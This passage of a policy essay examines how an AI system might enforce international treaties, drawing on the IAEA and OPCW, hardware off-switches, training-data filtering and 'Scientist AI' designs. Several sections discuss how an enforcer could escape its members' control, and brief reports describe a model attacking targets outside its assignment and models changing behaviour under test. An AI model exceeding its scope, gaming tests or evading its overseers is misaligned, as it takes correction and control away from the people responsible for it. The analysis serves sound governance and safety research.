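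Hostile members therefore restrain an organisation only if they can block it, through a veto or a firm habit of consensus. Where a majority can outvote them, their obstruction elsewhere may push new work into the organisation. With that condition, this explanation accounts for more of the IAEA's and the OPCW's histories than weakness or expertise does, and it helps to explain why the budget mattered mainly when members disagreed. Control over staff is still part of the explanation, and it has the clearest record in the comparison of UN bodies. A designer who copied the IAEA's budget rules and technical focus but put a single government in charge might leave out the IAEA's main restraint.

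## What would an AI enforcer be?

Proposals to do for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear material can refer to different arrangements, which are easy to confuse but differ in who makes the decisions. A human agency might inspect the companies that develop AI. Human officials might use AI tools to help them decide. Or an AI system might itself be the enforcer, detecting breaches of a rule and either acting against them or triggering action by others.

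| Arrangement | Example | Who decides? | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency that inspects AI | A proposed International AI Agency | Officials and member states | Member states |
| AI tool for human officials | A program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending | A judge | The court |
| AI enforcer | A system with military power that upholds a treaty | The AI system | The AI system |

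### An IAEA for AI

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" multiplied in 2023, when the Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who proposed one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for the most powerful models, check compliance and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear material and spreads nuclear technology.

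Monitoring would start with checks that companies had published what they promised. Later, auditors might send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn nothing else about the work. Belfield also proposes a companion treaty under which countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Like the loss of IAEA assistance, this penalty would matter least to a self-sufficient country.

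*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the IAEA and the OPCW as the strongest precedents for AI rules with binding obligations and inspections. It describes the nuclear rules as agreed, enforced and verified, but this overstates how well they were enforced, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty to stop all countries from advancing towards AI far more capable than humans. An Executive Council would govern the treaty's agency, as at the OPCW, but its only initial members would be the United States and China. Both countries would also gather their own evidence of compliance. If each could block the other, their rivalry might restrain the agency, as great-power rivalry has sometimes restrained the IAEA. But it would not protect other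 countries if the two agreed to act at their expense.

Much of the technical work covers how to detect violations but not how to enforce agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers governments that might spend billions of dollars hiding a violation, but puts enforcement out of scope. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws lessons on institutional design from the IAEA and the OPCW, and also concentrates on verification.

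### Nobody can copy plutonium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of those also stress its limits, citing the agency's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it helps show what will not work.

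Belfield replied in 2024 that the main governments already agreed to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. He expected tests by a network of national AI safety institutes to supply evidence where they disagreed. Rost reports in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that the network has since weakened because the United States withdrew from joint testing.

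A more basic difference is that anyone can copy software. Nuclear accountancy works because any plutonium that leaves a plant is then missing from it. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. A thief can copy the file without removing it, so an inspector who counted files would find nothing missing.

Many developers publish their models' weights. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some on consumer hardware. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

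Belfield answers that training a leading model is a physical process, even if the result is not. If trends continued, he wrote, the largest training run in 2030 would need five gigawatts of electricity and the equivalent of tens of millions of the chips in use when he was writing, which would be hard to hide. Many steps in the AI supply chain also depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Inspectors could therefore monitor chips instead of models.

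This answer works well for training but poorly afterwards, because a model trained under full inspection can still leak. Belfield also concedes that his plans would make much less sense if developers learned to train strong models with far less computing power or on scattered machines.

Watching chips does not reveal what a model can do, either. Rost argues that the IAEA's reports carry weight because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it has none, and some models recognise a test and change their behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a similar point in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, using an example from the Cold War. Two Soviet missiles looked identical, but a treaty banned only one of them, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons.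 Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce comparable evidence that all experts would accept.

Rost's contrast is a little too strong, because the IAEA also cannot prove that a country has no hidden material. But when its inspectors can examine a container of plutonium, they can determine what it is and how much there is. AI inspectors with full access to a model might still not know what it could do.

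### Tools that advise, and tools that act

COMPAS is an AI tool that informs a human decision. It estimates statistically whether a defendant will commit another crime, and some American judges consult it when sentencing. Rost reports that it predicts only slightly better than untrained volunteers. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it but ruled that its score must not determine a sentence. The court could not examine the formula, which is a trade secret, so it also required written warnings about the program's limits.

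An inspectorate could use AI in the same advisory way, for example to search satellite images or, as some IAEA inspectors wanted, to work out a country's possible routes to a bomb. The tool is not an enforcer as long as a person makes the decision, but a person who cannot follow its reasoning has little basis for overruling it.

Some proposed verification tools could also enforce the rules they check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues urge caution about mechanisms that double as enforcement tools,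 and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

Gomes proposes building some enforcement into the hardware, under rules a group of states could set. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and check in regularly with an authority. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some capabilities but not shut down at once.

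Most existing chips cannot do all this, and older ones would stay in use for years. Even a chip that could would be more like a car-park barrier than an AI enforcer, because it would not weigh evidence or interpret the rule. But it would respond to a breach without waiting for a person to decide. Gomes expects states to add rules as trust grows, which would be authorised expansion.

### A treaty with its own army

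Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes a far more powerful kind of enforcer. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One example is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

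Governments that distrust each other may all want a treaty but fear that one of them will break it later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that these governments could jointly design AI systems to embody their compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it, so that no government would have to trust another's future leaders.

The treaty's meaning would also have to survive. The founders could discuss a wide range of hard cases with an AI system and store copies of it in many places, using error correction to keep the copies identical. When a new dilemma arose, the institution could start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies differently and see whether they agreed. Systems doing the daily work would learn things that might change their goals, so other systems would supervise and test them, and the institution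 could frequently reset them to an earlier state. Because AI would also do the work of soldiers and engineers, the institution would not depend on people who might mutiny or strike.

The three argue that such an enforcer could be built, but they do not predict that anyone will build it. They consider their arguments about storing goals and defeating rivals solid. They are less sure that anyone could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how. This uncertain step is also the most dangerous one, because an enforcer with slightly wrong goals and an unbeatable army would be very hard to correct.

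More recent treaty proposals are less ambitious. The draft agreement on superintelligence, for instance, leaves decisions to a council of governments. *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead asks whether each party's own AI would obey an agreement. A state acts only through its agents, so other states will hesitate to sign if it cannot show that its AI agents will carry out orders to comply. AI that reliably obeyed treaties would remove part of the need for a central enforcer. But each government would have to check the others' AI, and would run into Rost's problem that tests cannot prove that a model will never do something.

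### Why enforce so little?

Governments can fix a mistake in an ordinary treaty by renegotiating it, but a mistake in a system designed to resist change might last for thousands of years. This danger, known as lock-in, is a reason to give such a system very few rules.

Some people therefore favour a minimal pluralist framework, a small set of shared rules that lets people live by different values. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended something similar in 1974. His minimal state would protect people from force, theft and fraud, and leave them free to form whatever communities they liked.

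A short list of rules is also easier to agree on. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that many groups could agree that certain catastrophes must never happen. People who are unsure what kind of future they want could still protect the conditions for working it out. The paper says it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

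Even a minimal framework is not neutral, however. A rule that anyone may leave a community has to set an age at which a child may do so. A religious group that raises its children apart from the outside world could lose something under almost any age limit.

Expanding the enforcer's jurisdiction would defeat the purpose of the framework. A religious community and a secular state might both trust it to ban a weapon, but if they thought it might later decide what their schools should teach, they would have a reason to refuse it that power at the start, or to arm themselves against it. A country that disliked the OPCW's new powers in 2018 could leave, but an enforcer responsible for keeping a weapon out of everyone's hands could not do its job if it let anyone leave.

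Requiring members to authorise any expansion of an AI enforcer's mandate would do little to protect a minority. If a majority could add rules by vote, as one did at the OPCW, the next vote could end everyone else's freedom to live differently.

Even a single rule, such as a ban on a weapon, can lead to a very wide jurisdiction if the enforcer must make sure that nobody can ever overturn it. The enforcer may then need powers that the rule doesn't mention. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution that wanted to stay dominant might have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It might also restrict technologies or ideas that threatened its stability, though according to the paper this would probably be unnecessary. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. The paper argues that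 a rich future society would have the resources to do this, but that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

### A model case

A much smaller AI enforcer could have one rule: nobody may make, keep or use a biological weapon that spreads from person to person. A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate.

The enforcer's principals are the United States, China, India, the European Union and the African Union, which act through a council. Four of the five can decide a case, but any change to the rule or to the system's powers needs all five. The system may take only these actions:

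- Read records and sensor data from the laboratories and equipment makers that its treaty lists.
- Ask an operator to explain a discrepancy.
- Send its evidence to all five principals at the same time.
- Switch off listed equipment for up to 72 hours.
- Keep the equipment off for longer if the council votes for it.

The AI enforcer has no weapons and cannot freeze bank accounts, but it can switch off equipment, which gives it stronger powers than the IAEA's inspectors have.

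Suppose a vaccine laboratory's equipment runs every night, but its records show no night work. The system asks why and gets no convincing answer. It switches off the equipment and sends its evidence to the council, which has three days to decide. The same data might also show that the laboratory is evading taxes or secretly testing drugs on prisoners, but the system has to ignore both, even if some of its principals want the information.

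Harder cases would be a government that plans to cut spending on laboratory security, or a scientist about to publish a technique that could help a weapon-maker. Neither has broken the rule, but a system that aimed only to prevent such weapons would have a reason to stop both.

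## Could the same limits be built into an AI enforcer?

The principals of an AI enforcer would want limits that do not depend on how the AI interprets its own rule. An engineer could try to copy three limits from the IAEA and the OPCW: members control the money, staff have narrow skills, and the body has no power to coerce. None of these fully explains why the two bodies stayed near their mandates, and each would work differently in an AI.

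### Computing power as a budget

An AI system has no payroll, but it needs chips and electricity to run. Members could supply these for a fixed period, after which the system would stop unless they chose to renew the supply.

Hardware could make the expiry automatic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding a simple version to some existing chips through a software update, though an attacker with expensive equipment might get around it.

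*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version that would be much harder to defeat. Thousands of small circuits in the chip each control some minor but essential operation, such as routing data. Each circuit has a counter that starts at zero when the chip powers up. To raise the counter, the circuit sends out a random number, and whoever holds the secret key signs that number and returns it as a licence. The circuit checks the signature and raises its counter. Each operation lowers the counter, and the circuit stops when it reaches zero. An old licence can't be reused because the random number is new each time. A thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up only about half a percent of the chip's area.

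Petrie prefers expiring permissions to an "off" command because a shielded chip in an unknown place would never receive the command. Likewise, an enforcer that ignored an order to stop would still run out of permission. But destroying every copy of the keys used to renew permission would stop the chips for good, and a cheating state might consider this an easy way to get rid of its inspector.

Petrie leaves open who should give permission, but suggests that several independent parties share control of the key. In the model case, these would be the five principals, and the number of signatures they require matters a lot.

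| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the system | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | One government can keep a faulty system running |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | A bare majority can keep it running against the other two |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | A suspect and one ally can shut it down |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Any government can shut it down alone |

The OPCW-UN investigation in Syria was in the position of the bottom row, since Russia could end it with a single veto.

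*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the same choice for rules built into AI chips in general. In its basic plan, every approving state must sign any change to the rules, and each version expires after a set period, for example three months. A majority can extend the existing version, so no single state can make the rules lapse by refusing to agree on a new one. For licences that let a chip run at all, the paper suggests accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that nobody's chips stop unless all of those states refuse to sign. This protects chip owners from a vindictive government, but it would be a poor rule for an enforcer, because one friendly government could keep the system running after the other four had lost confidence in it. Requiring three signatures out of five seems the least bad choice for the model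 case.

### What a licence could pay for

A computing licence could be more specific than a budget. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that check how an AI chip is used. A chip fitted with these might block every large task not listed in its rules. Members could then license only the software that compares laboratory records. The OPCW's members cannot restrict their dues in this way, because the money goes into a common fund.

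The method fails where the same computation can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. *International Security Applications* concedes that misuse often depends on what people do with a result, which a chip cannot detect. Producing a report that names a culprit may take hardly more computing power than producing one that names only the weapon.

The licensing system could also allow mission creep. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a signed update could change who may approve later updates, or how many votes those updates need. Suppose four of the five principals could approve routine software repairs. One of these repairs might also lower, from five to three, the number of votes needed to change the rule itself. The fifth government would need engineers who could find that change in the code before it took effect.

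### Who can still pull the plug?

Refusing a licence works only if the enforcer cannot get computing power elsewhere. The system in the model case monitors laboratories, so it needs no access to data centres. But an enforcer of an AI treaty might well guard chips, and could come to control the buildings, deliveries or keys on which its own licence depends. The members' refusal would then have no effect. To prevent this, they would have to keep the keys on machines the system could not reach, and have people guard its hardware. A copy could still run without a licence on older chips that have no locks.

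A large supplier could also stop the system by withholding resources. If most of the machines were in one country, its government could cut their electricity without waiting for a vote, much as late American dues stopped work at the OPCW in 2026. Software is easy to copy, so each of the five principals could host enough chips to run the whole system, and no single host could then shut it down. But any host could try to keep a private copy running after the others had stopped theirs, so the system would need the licences as well. The few companies that make advanced chips could still refuse to sell replacements, but that would take years to have an effect.

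Much of this hardware does not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 such mechanisms for feasibility. Built-in off-switches still need research and development. Shared control, in which several parties must sign before a training run begins, is "speculative". It has no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when one party fails to respond. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Many states would also not accept chips that a rival could disable, and this political objection may be harder to overcome. Ansari thinks it is enough for such hardware to reveal tampering, and compares this to IAEA verification.

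### Keeping the system ignorant

Chemists cannot easily do an economist's job because their training is narrow. A similarly narrow AI would be a model that never learned other subjects. A language model learns from huge amounts of text, so its developers can remove the text about a subject before training begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long such ignorance lasts. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Some models learned from ordinary text and others from text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a specialist word list, about 8 percent of the collection. The strictest filter removed all of them. A gentler one used a second program to restore harmless biology during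 the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

The researchers then tested the models on related but harmless biological knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also added a format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

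For comparison, the researchers took models trained on ordinary text and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles how a trained model processes harmful text.

| Test | Filtered before training | Circuit breaking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Little knowledge | Little knowledge |
| More training on unrelated text | Still little knowledge | Knowledge soon returned |
| More training on the removed subject | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
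| Answer supplied with the question | Used it | Mostly failed to use it |
| More training, with the answer supplied | Failed | Failed |

Ten thousand training steps is more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit this is still not many, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think getting good text on the removed subject may be the bigger obstacle.

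Two later studies used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed single words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as badly on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only about 30-fold. The effect of removing words and fragments grew with model size, and the models retained knowledge of biology and other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered the data and also pushed a model away from medical text during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

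All these models are small, so the results may not carry over to the much larger ones an enforcer would probably need. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some capabilities, but warns that it is costly, makes errors and can damage the rest of the data.

The effort of retraining an AI helps guard against mission creep. A government that wanted to turn a weapons inspector into a tax inspector would have to retrain it, and the other principals could refuse to license the computing power. They would get a warning, as the OPCW's members do when new posts appear in the draft budget. But the fourth row of the table shows an easier way, which is for the government to supply the tax code along with the question.

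Filtering therefore needs restricted inputs. Like the OPCW's blinded analysers, an AI enforcer could receive only the data its treaty lists, such as certain records and sensor readings. Its output could also have a fixed format, like the IAEA's statement on unaccounted-for material. A report form might have spaces for the laboratory, the equipment, the size of the discrepancy and a probability, but none for remarks about the government.

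Such a form is easy to keep within a mandate, but a council voting on an accusation will also want to know the reasons. A useful explanation needs something close to free text, which gives the system room to go beyond its mandate. Even then, Rost argues, disclosure helps only while the overseers can judge what they read, and it helps less as the system's abilities increasingly exceed theirs.

### Too ignorant to catch a cheat?

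The filtering studies each removed one subject from a general model. A narrow enforcer would need nearly everything removed except one subject, which in the model case is the one O'Brien and colleagues removed.

Some of the evidence of cheating would not be biological. UNSCOM needed some knowledge of trade as well as microbiology to ask about Iraq's imports. A government hiding a programme today might buy equipment through shell companies, invent a night-shift roster or forge maintenance logs. To detect this, an AI system would have to understand accounting, several languages and how people cover their tracks. Such a system could also find tax evasion. The IAEA had the same difficulty when it needed analysts who worked more like detectives.

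The principals could divide the work among several narrow models, one for electricity use, another for staff records and a third for purchases, and let human analysts combine the results. Each model would then have no information about the others' subjects. But some cheating shows up only when somebody compares all the records at once, and the human analysts might be too slow or too few to find it.

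### A system that only answers questions

A broadly knowledgeable system might still be safe if it could only report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the fullest version of this idea in 2025, under the name "Scientist AI". It would develop theories about the world from evidence but would not act on the world. It is also meant to have no goals, whereas the IAEA's inspectors have careers and opinions even though they lack the power to coerce.

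*AI Safety* (2026) describes the design, which centres on a Predictor that estimates how probable an event is or what an action would probably lead to. Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can be dangerous if its forecasts influence events. A system that predicted a bank run might cause one and be rewarded for being right. The Predictor's training is therefore "consequence-invariant", which roughly means that the Predictor gains nothing from the effects of its answers. This is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people, hide information or acquire influence.

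The training also separates statements from facts. If a company says that its product is safe, the data records that the company said so, and the Predictor has to infer separately whether the claim is true. This would suit a verification body well, because a state's declaration that it has destroyed its weapons would count as evidence of what it declared, and one government's tip about another would be treated the same way. The IAEA's staff had to make this distinction themselves when they exposed the forged documents about Iraqi uranium purchases.

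Narrow expertise is less important for a Scientist AI because the design limits what the Predictor does with its knowledge. The Predictor may therefore have as much knowledge of tax and trade as of viruses, which helps it detect cheating.

One objection is that the Predictor would be only part of a larger system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a surrounding program, called a scaffold, that puts questions to the Predictor and may also call on other tools, including AI agents that nobody fully trusts. The paper accepts that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not, and it advises against releasing the Predictor without a scaffold because people could misuse it. On its own, the Predictor could estimate whether an opposition politician is evading tax as easily as whether a laboratory is making a weapon. The mandate would therefore depend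 on the list of questions the scaffold may ask. People can at least read such a list, unlike a model's billions of parameters.

The design also uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to block another system's actions when their estimated risk is too high. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) offers a proof that no guardrail, defined as a program that decides whether another program may run, can be both "sound" (stopping every dangerous program) and "complete" (stopping only dangerous ones). A guardrail that blocked everything would be sound, but useless. The result is less of a problem for an enforcer than for a general assistant, because it concerns arbitrary programs, and the principals could limit an enforcer to a few fixed actions. They could also accept that the guardrail will sometimes block a harmless action.

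The Predictor could also be honest but wrong. *AI and World Models* (2026) stresses that a Scientist AI depends on a model of the world, and that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks both for this model and for reasoning from it. A system with a poor model of how laboratories work would accuse innocent ones. *Safety from Honesty* gives a safety theorem for the version with a guardrail, but a theorem about a design cannot show that a particular trained system has the properties the theorem assumes.

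### From a suspicion to a vote

The vaccine laboratory from the model case, which runs at night without explanation, shows how this might work. In this version, the system cannot switch anything off. The numbers below are invented.

Electricity readings and staff records arrive as statements about what the meters and the laboratory reported. The scaffold then sends the Predictor a permitted query for the probability that the laboratory is making a banned weapon. Suppose one listed laboratory in a thousand is making one, and unexplained night running is 60 times as likely at a guilty laboratory as at an honest one. The probability for a laboratory with unexplained night running is then about 6 percent.

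The council has decided in advance that any probability of guilt above 5 percent justifies a question. A human official sends the question, because asking it warns the laboratory and so counts as an action. The laboratory answers that its staff were calibrating equipment, but the door records show that nobody came in. If a guilty laboratory is ten times as likely as an innocent one to give an answer that the records contradict, the probability of guilt rises to about 38 percent.

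That is above the council's second threshold, 25 percent, so the scaffold fills in a form and sends it with the evidence to all five principals at once. Each government reruns the calculation on its own copy. One objects that the true rate of cheating is more like one laboratory in ten thousand, which would lower the probability to about 6 percent on the same evidence. The system cannot settle this from the night-time records. Even on the original figures, nearly two-thirds of laboratories reported on such evidence would be innocent.

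The council then votes on whether to have officials shut down the equipment and send in inspectors. Four of the five principals must agree, so a government that wants to protect the laboratory needs only one ally. The equipment keeps running in the meantime, which may weaken deterrence.

Like the IAEA's significant quantity, the two thresholds look technical but partly reflect how many false alarms governments will tolerate and how many inspectors they will pay for. The form also restricts the system more than it restricts the principals. It has no space for reporting tax evasion, but the attached records might reveal evasion to any government that read them. To prevent this, the principals would have to agree to receive only records relevant to the suspicion.

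### Do AI systems keep to an assigned scope?

The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment when its cyber safeguards were off (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). OpenAI then shelved a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

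Both findings concern general-purpose agents that can take many steps on a computer. A Predictor that fills in a form has far fewer ways to go wrong, so the findings are weak evidence about whether a Scientist AI would work. But they show that developers of leading systems cannot yet rely on telling a system the limits of its job. The OPCW could largely rely on telling its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria the limits of its job, and the mission did not name attackers.

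Filtering a model's training data probably cannot keep it within its assignment. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model picks up from a small share of its training text, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Exceeding an assignment looks more like a tendency than a fact. Tests cannot settle whether a model will stay within its limits either, since it may recognise that it is being tested. An enforcer's limits should therefore hold even if the model tries to exceed them. One such limit is giving the model no way to switch off equipment, rather than instructing it not to do so.

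### Thousands of identical inspectors

An AI enforcer could double its number of inspectors by adding computing power, without recruiting or training anyone. The principals could also run a test that is impossible with people, giving two copies the same file, except that the laboratory is in China in one and in the United States in the other, and checking whether the answers differ. But identical copies make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them is hardly better evidence than one copy's answer. Human inspectors can disagree, as one did at Douma, which at least alerted outsiders to a question about the evidence. A cheat who stole a copy could also keep revising false records and testing them on it until they passed.

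An AI enforcer's speed would make it harder to supervise. In the pollution annex example, inspectors needed five years of unnoticed reports to set a precedent. An AI system could produce as many reports in an afternoon, and a council that meets a few times a year could not read them all. The members might limit the number of reports, or rule that no practice becomes part of the mandate without a vote, however often the system has repeated it.

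Staff turnover has no exact counterpart either. The seven-year limit at the IAEA and the OPCW affects officials because they know they will soon leave, but an AI system has no next job. Replacing its model would be like replacing every inspector at once, and the new model might interpret the rule differently even though nobody had voted to change it. The principals could run each new version on a file of old cases and check for changed verdicts before putting it to work. In the comparison of sixteen UN bodies, control over staff had the clearest link with restraint. For an AI enforcer, the equivalent is control over who chooses the model and when it is replaced.

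An AI system could still be used for the kind of spying that ruined UNSCOM, even though it has no nationality and no government job to return to. The leading developers are companies in a few countries, and a government with influence over the developer might hide a preference in the model, or a way to extract data. The other principals might not find it even with full access. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes, but there is no equally direct way to examine a trained model.

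Human staff offer some protection here because they can report what they see. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers among the more readily available ways to verify an AI agreement, but say success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A violation is hard to keep secret in a secretariat with employees from a hundred countries. If an AI enforcer replaced most of those employees, the only people who knew that one government had tampered with it might all work for that government.

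## Can an enforcer be both narrow and strong enough?

A government that dislikes the IAEA's inspectors can throw them out, as North Korea did. It could not count on doing the same to an enforcer strong enough to stop a determined government. Limits on an enforcer's money, knowledge and hardware all assume that somebody is still able to impose them, which is a matter of relative strength. The difficulty can be put as an argument:

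1. The verification bodies stayed near their mandates largely because their members remained stronger than they were.
2. An enforcer of a lasting framework must be able to stop its strongest violator.
3. A body that can do this is stronger than any single member.
4. The members therefore cannot restrain it in the way they restrain the IAEA and the OPCW.

The argument would apply to a human army as well, but human soldiers can refuse an order to turn on the governments they serve.

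### How much did the members' strength matter?

The members' strength only partly explains why some bodies kept to narrow mandates, because the ILO and UNESCO were also far weaker than their members and still took on new work. Rivalry among members and control over staff explain more of the difference.

The members' strength let them survive overreach by the IAEA. A government that thought the agency had gone too far could refuse entry, stop paying or leave, and the agency could do little more than report it. Members could accept a somewhat vague mandate because they could deal with the consequences later. This weaker claim is enough for the argument.

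An enforcer of a lasting rule would have to close some of these exits. A country may leave the NPT on 90 days' notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other countries could attack its facilities even after it had left if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

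### Does the enforcer have to win a war?

An enforcer would often only need to make cheating not worth the risk. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a violation, and the enforcer catches 80 percent of violators. Any penalty above 12.5 then makes the government worse off on average if it cheats, regardless of which side has the bigger army. Stopping a weapons programme does not always take an army either. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, though Iran went on enriching uranium.

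Neither point helps much against a violation that needs to succeed only once. A penalty is little use after somebody has released a contagious weapon. A framework meant to last will also face violators whom no penalty deters. If the chance of facing one is 1 percent in each decade, the chance of facing at least one in a thousand years is about 63 percent.

The enforcer needs to be able to stop the strongest violator if the harm is irreversible or the framework has to last for a very long time. Unfortunately, these are the cases for which people propose an AI enforcer.

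### Stronger than each, weaker than all

An enforcer could be stronger than a government in just one respect. The system in the model case can switch off laboratory equipment for 72 hours, which would annoy a great power without threatening its independence. But a narrow capability can give broad leverage. If a country's hospitals, banks and air defences all ran on advanced chips, a system that could switch those chips off could extract almost any concession.

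An enforcer can be stronger than any one member government without being stronger than all of them together. Suppose strength could be measured and added up, and the five members have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units. An enforcer with 35 could overpower any one of them, but together they have 100, and the two strongest could restrain it by themselves. If the strongest member sided with the enforcer, those two would have 65 units against the others' 70. If the two strongest did, their side would have 90 against 45. The coalition is therefore a good safeguard against an enforcer acting alone, but a poor one if its most powerful members side with the enforcer.

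The members would also have to act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models a similar problem inside a state. Citizens can protect their rights against a ruler only if they coordinate, which is hard without some central direction because their situations differ. He concludes that limits on officials last only if officials have an interest in respecting them.

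An enforcer that overreached against one member at a time would cause the same trouble, because the other four might benefit from the harm to their rival. A narrow mandate helps because five governments can agree fairly easily that a weapons inspector has no authority to close a school, while they could argue for months about whether it had used "reasonable" force.

### Why armies often obey

Most governments already depend on an army that could overthrow them. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) examine the old worry that any army strong enough to protect a state is strong enough to seize it. They argue that a serious outside threat can keep an army loyal, because a general who takes over must face the threat himself.

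In their model, a side's chance of winning a fight depends on its share of the total force. For a general of ordinary competence, the benefit of a coup works out as

chance of beating the threat × (chance the coup succeeds − general's share under the ruler) − cost of the coup

Suppose a general has 4 units of force and the ruler's own guards have 1, so a coup would succeed 80 percent of the time. Ruling is worth 1 to the general and his share under the ruler is worth 0.5, so if he beats the outside threat, a coup raises his expected payoff by 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. Attempting the coup reduces his payoff by 0.1 whether or not he beats the threat. If the threat has 1 unit of force, he has an 80 percent chance of beating it, and the coup is worth 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.14. If the threat has 16 units, his chance falls to 20 percent and the coup is worth −0.04, so he stays loyal.

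The army again becomes a danger to the ruler when its general knows more about the threat than she does. A ruler who expects a threat of 16 units may equip an army that turns on her once its general learns that the threat is only 1 unit. An AI enforcer would probably know more than its principals about who was building weapons, because its job would be to find out. The members could narrow this gap by receiving the raw data themselves, as the CTBTO's members can.

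Success might be a bigger problem, because an enforcer that disarmed every violator would remove the threat that, in this model, keeps a guardian loyal. But the model assumes that every general would like to rule. An AI system without that ambition would stay loyal with or without a threat, but its principals would need to be sure that it lacked the ambition, which tests cannot prove.

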